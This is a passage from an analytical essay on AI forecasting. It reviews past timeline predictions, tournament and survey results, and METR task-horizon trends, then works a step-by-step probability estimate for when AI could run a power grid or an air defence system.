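There is moderate evidence that forecasters tend to place AI about twenty years away. Almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and forecasters often differed by fifty years. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the predictions in this collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011–12. Members of such groups influence each other, so the 95 predictions provide much less evidence than 95 independent ones would.

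Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but the researchers thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities.

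| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more about it, but people who expect it soon are also more likely to choose that career. The table can't separate these explanations. A forecaster who wants an expert opinion on AI for power grids will have the same problem, because many of the people who know most about such systems are trying to build them.

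### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the clearest evidence that forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. Participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known.

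The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
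| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four surprises may have a single cause, because all four results depended on language models getting better and forecasters could have underestimated that one trend. The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four happening was about 3 in 100,000 if the results were independent, and 2.3 per cent, the probability of the least likely one, if they were as closely linked as possible. One underestimate would still be a bad miss, but it would be much weaker evidence of a general bias than four separate misses.

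The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000. Experts were closer than superforecasters on AI but further off on both climate questions, which suggests that experts were more optimistic about technology in general.

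Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not accurate enough to show that the group beat trend extrapolation.

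The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Their success is therefore weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it seems.

Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so it gave no reason to trust the long-term views of the more worried participants over those of the less worried, or vice versa.

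### Benchmark contests and AI 2027

Forecasters in an earlier contest had also underestimated progress on two of these benchmarks. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls that the forecasters had thought scores as high as the first year's very unlikely. He and the experts he spoke to had also expected lower scores, so he began to publish his own forecasts. The first deadline passed during the 2022 tournament, so its participants could have learned that these forecasts had been too low, but their own forecasts for the same tests were also too low.

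By 2025 the underestimate had largely disappeared, at least among people who follow AI closely. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected AI that could outperform people at every task by 2030. They differed greatly from the tournament's superforecasters, so their better results don't show that forecasters in general had learned from the earlier misses.

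Ajeya Cotra, who created the biological anchors model, made a similar mistake about revenue. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at almost everything. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the early part of the scenario with what happened. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 per cent.

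Part of that miss may reflect flaws in the benchmark rather than a misjudgment of how well AI can program. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's roughly 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but was marked wrong on all of those would score about 84 per cent, just below the forecast. Models could still score higher if they had seen the answers in training, and OpenAI found that this had also happened.

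How well the forecast of task horizons has done depends on which version is graded. METR's 80 per cent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in its published graph, which contained an error. At 0.66 times the pace, a development that the scenario places two years away would take three years. The published graph is the better test of the forecast because readers saw that version, though the corrected trajectory is the better test of the model.

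The AI Futures Project deserves credit for checking its work and reporting the error, but it chose how to grade itself. So does the State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions for the following year. It has graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits count as half. The predictions don't come with probabilities, so it is hard to judge how good that record is.

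Nearly all of these forecasts covered periods of less than five years. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes 111 questions on AI progress that it commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. Some of the questions covered more than six years, which is unusually long for AI forecasts that have been scored, but still not long-range.

### Current dates for general AI

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked nearly the same questions since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave such machines a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2061. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the 50 per cent date 37 years away, in about 2059. The *2023 Expert Survey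 on Progress in AI*, which had 2,778 respondents, put it at 2047.

The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years, so these researchers weren't always placing AI the same number of years away. Most of the drop came between the last two surveys, as did ChatGPT's release. The researchers may have been responding sensibly to new evidence, but such a large change in one year also suggests that the earlier date was never very firm.

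The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Asking when AI will be able to do each of a grid dispatcher's tasks could therefore produce a much earlier date than asking when it will be able to do the dispatcher's job.

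The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. It defines AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume arrival by 2100, they are earlier than the dates by which the panel gives even odds. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

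Metaculus asks forecasters when two kinds of general AI will arrive. A "weakly general" system has to pass as human in a written conversation, do well on language and maths tests, and learn an old video game. A fully general one has to pass harder tests, including assembling a model car. On Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the fully general one.

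Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025 the expected wait on Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to about five, even for questions that involve robots. That implies a date of around 2030, so the 2032 date is later than the one forecast a year before. A forecaster who had extrapolated the fall in waiting times would have expected the date to keep moving closer.

Some sceptics expect human-level AI to take longer or to require a different approach. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI, meaning a system that could do any economically valuable task as well as a person, was about a decade away. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence but gives no date for reaching it.

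| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, AI Futures Project | AI that takes over most AI research | 2027 |
| Some AI company leaders, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Various definitions of AGI | 2027–30 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a physical task | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | Any economically valuable task at human level | Mid-2030s |
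| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 panel | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. Metaculus's harder question includes a physical task and the expert panel's doesn't, yet Metaculus's date is 18 years earlier. The panel's standard is stricter in another way, because AI has to beat top professionals in every job it covers. Who is forecasting may also matter. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose to forecast AGI may be more likely than others to expect it soon.

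Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models. The methods are not independent, though, which weakens the argument. The people who answer surveys read the compute models, and almost all of them see the same new AI systems and benchmark results, so one misleading trend could shift all the forecast dates at once.

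The panel's definition of AGI is useful for forecasting when AI could do control-room work. Grid dispatchers and air traffic controllers have mainly non-physical jobs, so an AI that met the definition would outperform most of them. AI is therefore at least as likely to be able to do a dispatcher's job by 2050 as to meet the definition by then, and probably much more likely, since it would need to master only one job. The comparison doesn't cover when such an AI would enter service.

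### From benchmarks to control rooms

If forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, they may also be underestimating how soon AI could run grids or air defences. The best argument is that both errors could have the same cause. The language models that beat the 2022 forecasts improved at maths, exams and reading together, and most of their developers' effort went into making them better in general. Much of the information in a control room is also numbers and text, so someone who underestimated in 2022 how quickly general models would improve would probably have underestimated how soon they could interpret alarms or plan repairs.

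The revenue forecasts strengthen this argument because customers don't pay for benchmark scores alone. Companies could raise those scores by training for the tests, without making AI much more useful. Forecasters underestimated revenue in 2025 even when they were right or too optimistic about benchmarks. At least in some markets, people adopted AI faster than those who study it expected.

However, most of those customers could try AI cheaply and stop using it if it failed. An employee can buy a subscription in minutes and correct a bad answer before anyone else sees it, but a utility can't hand control of its grid to AI so easily. Fast sales of chatbots and coding tools are therefore good evidence about how soon dispatchers will use AI for advice, but weak evidence about how soon AI will act on its own.

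The best argument against the inference is that forecasters have overestimated progress in physical technologies. The tournament's participants overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture while underestimating AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows a similar split in the predictions AI researchers made in 2016. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. But no robot could fold laundry as well as the best people when Asterisk compiled its table, though the researchers had expected one to do so by about 2021.

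These comparisons are imperfect too. Hydrogen and carbon capture depend mainly on the cost of plants and energy, while a control system for an existing grid may need little new equipment. AI had also not beaten the best players of Angry Birds, a video game that researchers had expected it to master by 2020. That delay had nothing to do with physical machinery and may have happened only because few people worked on the problem.

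Whether forecasts underestimate progress depends on who made them. The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but the FAA and DARPA were much too optimistic about automated air traffic control and battle management. If today's forecasts for AI in control rooms come from agencies and companies that want to build it, they may still be too early, even if independent forecasters underestimate progress in AI itself.

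The two errors could also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects that by 2034 AI will be good enough to run a grid, and allows six years for testing and installation, so the forecast is 2040. If the AI is ready in 2030 and testing and installation take six years as planned, the system enters service in 2036. If they take ten years, it enters service in 2040, and the forecast looks accurate even though both parts were off by four years.

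The inference therefore seems reasonable for a test that resembles a benchmark, such as keeping a simulated grid running through a week of faults. Because of the 2022 results, I would move a forecast for passing such a test somewhat earlier, but I would not move a forecast for routine service by the same amount.

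## Building one forecast from its parts

A forecaster can distinguish a capability test from routine service by dating each step separately and then combining the steps. For example, the forecast could be that an AI system will dispatch a regional power grid for 720 hours (30 days) without human intervention, and that it would succeed in 99 out of 100 such months. Engineers may watch, but the month counts as a failure if they have to change an order, or if customers lose power in an outage that a competent dispatcher would have prevented.

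### Eleven or twelve doublings

If an AI fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its 50 per cent horizon must be about 69 times the task's length for it to succeed 99 per cent of the time. A 720-hour task would therefore require a horizon of about 49,700 hours. METR's chart showed a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, so the horizon would have to double 11.6 times. That would take until early 2029 if it doubles every 89 days, spring 2030 if every four months, and early 2033 if every seven months.

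This calculation extrapolates a measure of software work far beyond its data. A horizon of 49,700 hours is about 25 years of full-time work, and nobody can time people on tasks that long. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that its data were too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95 per cent success.

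A more recent starting point changes the dates only slightly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. Extrapolating at that rate from 40 hours in autumn 2026 gives late 2029.

The assumption of a constant failure rate matters more. In Ord's model, the system can fail only about once in eight years of continuous operation, whether the month is one long task or 8,640 five-minute adjustments. If the failure rate changes during a task, the required horizon can be much shorter or much longer.

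Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the rate seem to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the rate is constant, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one task twice as long, so the curve for two successes should be exactly one doubling of task length away from the curve for one. A smaller gap suggests that the rate rises.

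Zhao found a gap of less than one doubling for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. A small gap may also mean only that human time measures difficulty poorly.

The table uses the Weibull curve again, with *k* above 1 for a rising failure rate. The value of 1.6 comes from averages that Zhao cites for runs repeated four times. Using it here assumes that dispatch is as difficult as a typical task of its length.

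| Failure rate during the month | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises (*k* = 1.6) | 9,900 hours | 9.3 | Mid-2029 |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 49,700 hours | 11.6 | Spring 2030 |
| Falls (*k* = 0.6) | 835,000 hours | 15.7 | Summer 2031 |

### Slower growth and harder work

Chips, electricity or investors' money could run short before then. If the growth of compute halves at the start of 2028, the horizon's doubling time rises from four months to eight in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which moves the date from spring 2030 to June 2032. A version of the model that includes research staff slows the horizon's growth by 45 per cent instead of 50, which would make the date about five months earlier than June 2032. Another version, in which extra compute gradually helps less, delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

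The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the new pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. A 50 per cent chance of a slowdown seems reasonable.

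AI may also be further behind on grid work than on METR's tasks. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work at AI companies equals about five doublings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Neither comparison involves a power grid, so five extra doublings is only a rough allowance.

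### From a good month to routine service

An unreliable system could get through one month without a failure by luck. A system with a horizon of 720 hours, which the four-month trend reaches in early 2028, would have an even chance of doing so. Showing 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 months without a failure, or 25 years on a single grid, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulators.

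A system that succeeds in exactly 99 per cent of months would pass that test only one time in 20. To have an even chance of passing, it would need about two more doublings. The dates below don't include those doublings, which would add almost a year and a half if each took eight months.

A demonstration here means that a system whose simulator results support the 99 per cent figure runs a real grid unattended for one month. Routine service means that several large control rooms normally run this way, so the forecast for it adds the lag of 6 to 12 years after demonstration that earlier systems suggest.

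| Step | 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software trend continues | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Doubling time doubles from 2028 | May 2030 | June 2032 | March 2038 |
| Grid work needs five more doublings | October 2032 | October 2035 | January 2044 |
| Routine service, after 6, 9 or 12 years | Late 2038 | Late 2044 | Early 2056 |

The last row exaggerates the likely range, because the fast column pairs the fastest trend with the shortest lag and the slow column pairs the slowest with the longest. A forecaster can correct for this by listing every combination of inputs and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the three doubling times have probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, and so do lags of 6, 9 and 12 years. Suppose also that a slowdown has a 50 per cent chance and the five extra doublings have a 75 per cent chance. These inputs give 36 combinations,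 and the one that leads to service in 2056 has a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 2 per cent.

The hit window then turns each date into a range. The middle column puts service in late 2044, almost 18 years after the end of 2026. The window extends 30 per cent of that lead time on either side, from mid-2039 to early 2050. The calculation spreads each combination's probability evenly over its window and adds up the parts that fall before the target date.

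Three more judgements reduce the totals. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the software trend lasts this long and carries over to grids, an 80 per cent chance that at least one utility gets permission for the unattended month, and a 60 per cent chance that a demonstrated system ever enters routine service.

| Milestone | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, before the three judgements | 81% | 98% |
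| Demonstration, after the first two | 32% | 39% |
| Routine service, before the three judgements | 9% | 80% |
| Routine service, after all three | 2% | 19% |

The forecast is therefore about a 2 per cent chance of routine service by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2046. The weights are opinions, so they don't justify more precise figures. The 2046 figure may be too low, because the calculation leaves out other routes, such as conventional grid software with a modest AI added. But the calculation also assumes that every date falls within its hit window if the trend holds, and only 14 to 35 per cent of past long-range forecasts did so. The inputs are also unlikely to be independent. A shortage of money could both slow compute and delay the installation of switches, which would make very late dates more likely than the calculation implies.

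### Which input matters most

The next table starts from service in late 2044 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Date of routine service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before 2028 | 89 days to 7 months | 2041 to 2053 | 11 years |
| Lag from demonstration to service | 6 to 12 years | 2041 to 2047 | 6 years |
| Shape of the failure rate | Rising to falling | 2043 to 2047 | 4 years |
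| Slowdown from 2028 | None to half the growth | 2040 to 2044 | 4 years |
| Extra difficulty of grid work | None to five doublings | 2041 to 2044 | 3 years |
| Horizon in May 2026 | 37 to 7 hours | 2044 to 2045 | Under 2 years |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most, because any error in it recurs with every doubling. It is also hard to estimate. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 11.6 doublings, that difference changes the date by 13 months. One-year forecasts can also be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

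If AI improves quickly, however, the lag between demonstration and deployment matters more. After a demonstration in 2029, installation and approval would still take 6 to 12 years, and a faster model would do little to shorten a utility's wait for switches.

The probability of service by 2046 depends most on the chance that the software trend applies to grids. Raising that chance from 25 to 75 per cent moves the result from 10 to 29 per cent, whereas using only the slowest or only the fastest doubling time gives 12 or 23 per cent. This input also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured a task horizon for grid control.

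### The same steps for an air defence

The horizon calculation is misleading for air defence because METR's tasks contain no opponent. An engagement may last ten minutes. If the failure rate is constant, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of only 11.5 hours would succeed at a ten-minute task 99 per cent of the time. METR's software measure had already passed 11.5 hours in early 2026, but that doesn't mean a language model could have defended a city.

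A more useful calculation compares how fast the enemy finds weaknesses with how fast the defenders fix them. A test-range score, even one of 99 per cent, measures neither. Suppose an attacker takes ten weeks to find a kind of attack that the software can't stop, and developers then need one week to fix it. If there is always another weakness to find, the defence is exposed for one week in every 11, or 9 per cent of the time. If retesting stretches the fix to six weeks, the defence is exposed for six weeks in every 16, or 38 per cent of the time.

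The order of the milestones can also change. A utility would probably want proof that a system works before giving up its dispatchers, whereas a government under attack may deploy one without proof because waiting seems worse. Permission could also come sooner, since some defences can already fire automatically under supervision.

For a system that assigns interceptors across a whole region's batteries and fires without approval for each shot, a reasonable guess might be a 70 per cent chance of a demonstration on a test range by 2036 and 85 per cent by 2046. The chance of routine service might be 20 per cent by 2036 and 40 per cent by 2046. These numbers are even less certain than those for the grid, because they aren't based on a measured trend. A forecast that the system would stop 99 per cent of attacks by an adapting enemy should have a much lower probability, and nobody could score it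 in peacetime.

### What should change the forecast

Several observations over the next few years would help to replace these guesses with evidence.

| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| The longest 50% horizon at the start of 2028 | About 110 hours fits a seven-month doubling time, 500 hours four months, and 1,750 hours 89 days |
| Compute still grows as fast in 2029 as in 2026 | Removes the slowdown and brings service forward by about four years |
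| An agent survives 998 of 1,000 simulated weeks on a realistic grid, with faults it has not seen before | Makes it much more likely that the software trend carries over |
| OpenAI's agents complete 80% of real four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 35% in October 2026 | Reduces the five extra doublings |
| A grid operator runs an AI alongside its dispatchers for a year and publishes every disagreement | Raises the chance of a demonstration, if the AI was usually right |
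| A regulator allows an unstaffed control room | Raises the chance of routine service |
| The first large project misses an early milestone by a year | Lengthens the lag |
| Independent testers attack an air defence and change tactics after each round | Provides a first estimate of how quickly an enemy finds weaknesses |

Progress on work that a program can't score is a weaker indicator, but still worth watching, because a dispatcher in a rare storm also has to make judgements that nobody can check until later. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates the best models' attempts at designing evaluations "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, though its staff found none of the designs useful.

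If an AI system ran a real grid unattended for a month, it would attract a lot of attention but should shift the forecast only modestly. A system that succeeds in 99 per cent of months is only about twice as likely to get through one month as a system that succeeds in half of them. Twelve successful months in a row would practically rule out the 50 per cent system, but not one that succeeds in 90 per cent of months. A 99 per cent system is only about three times as likely to get through the year as a 90 per cent system, which would fail about once every ten months.
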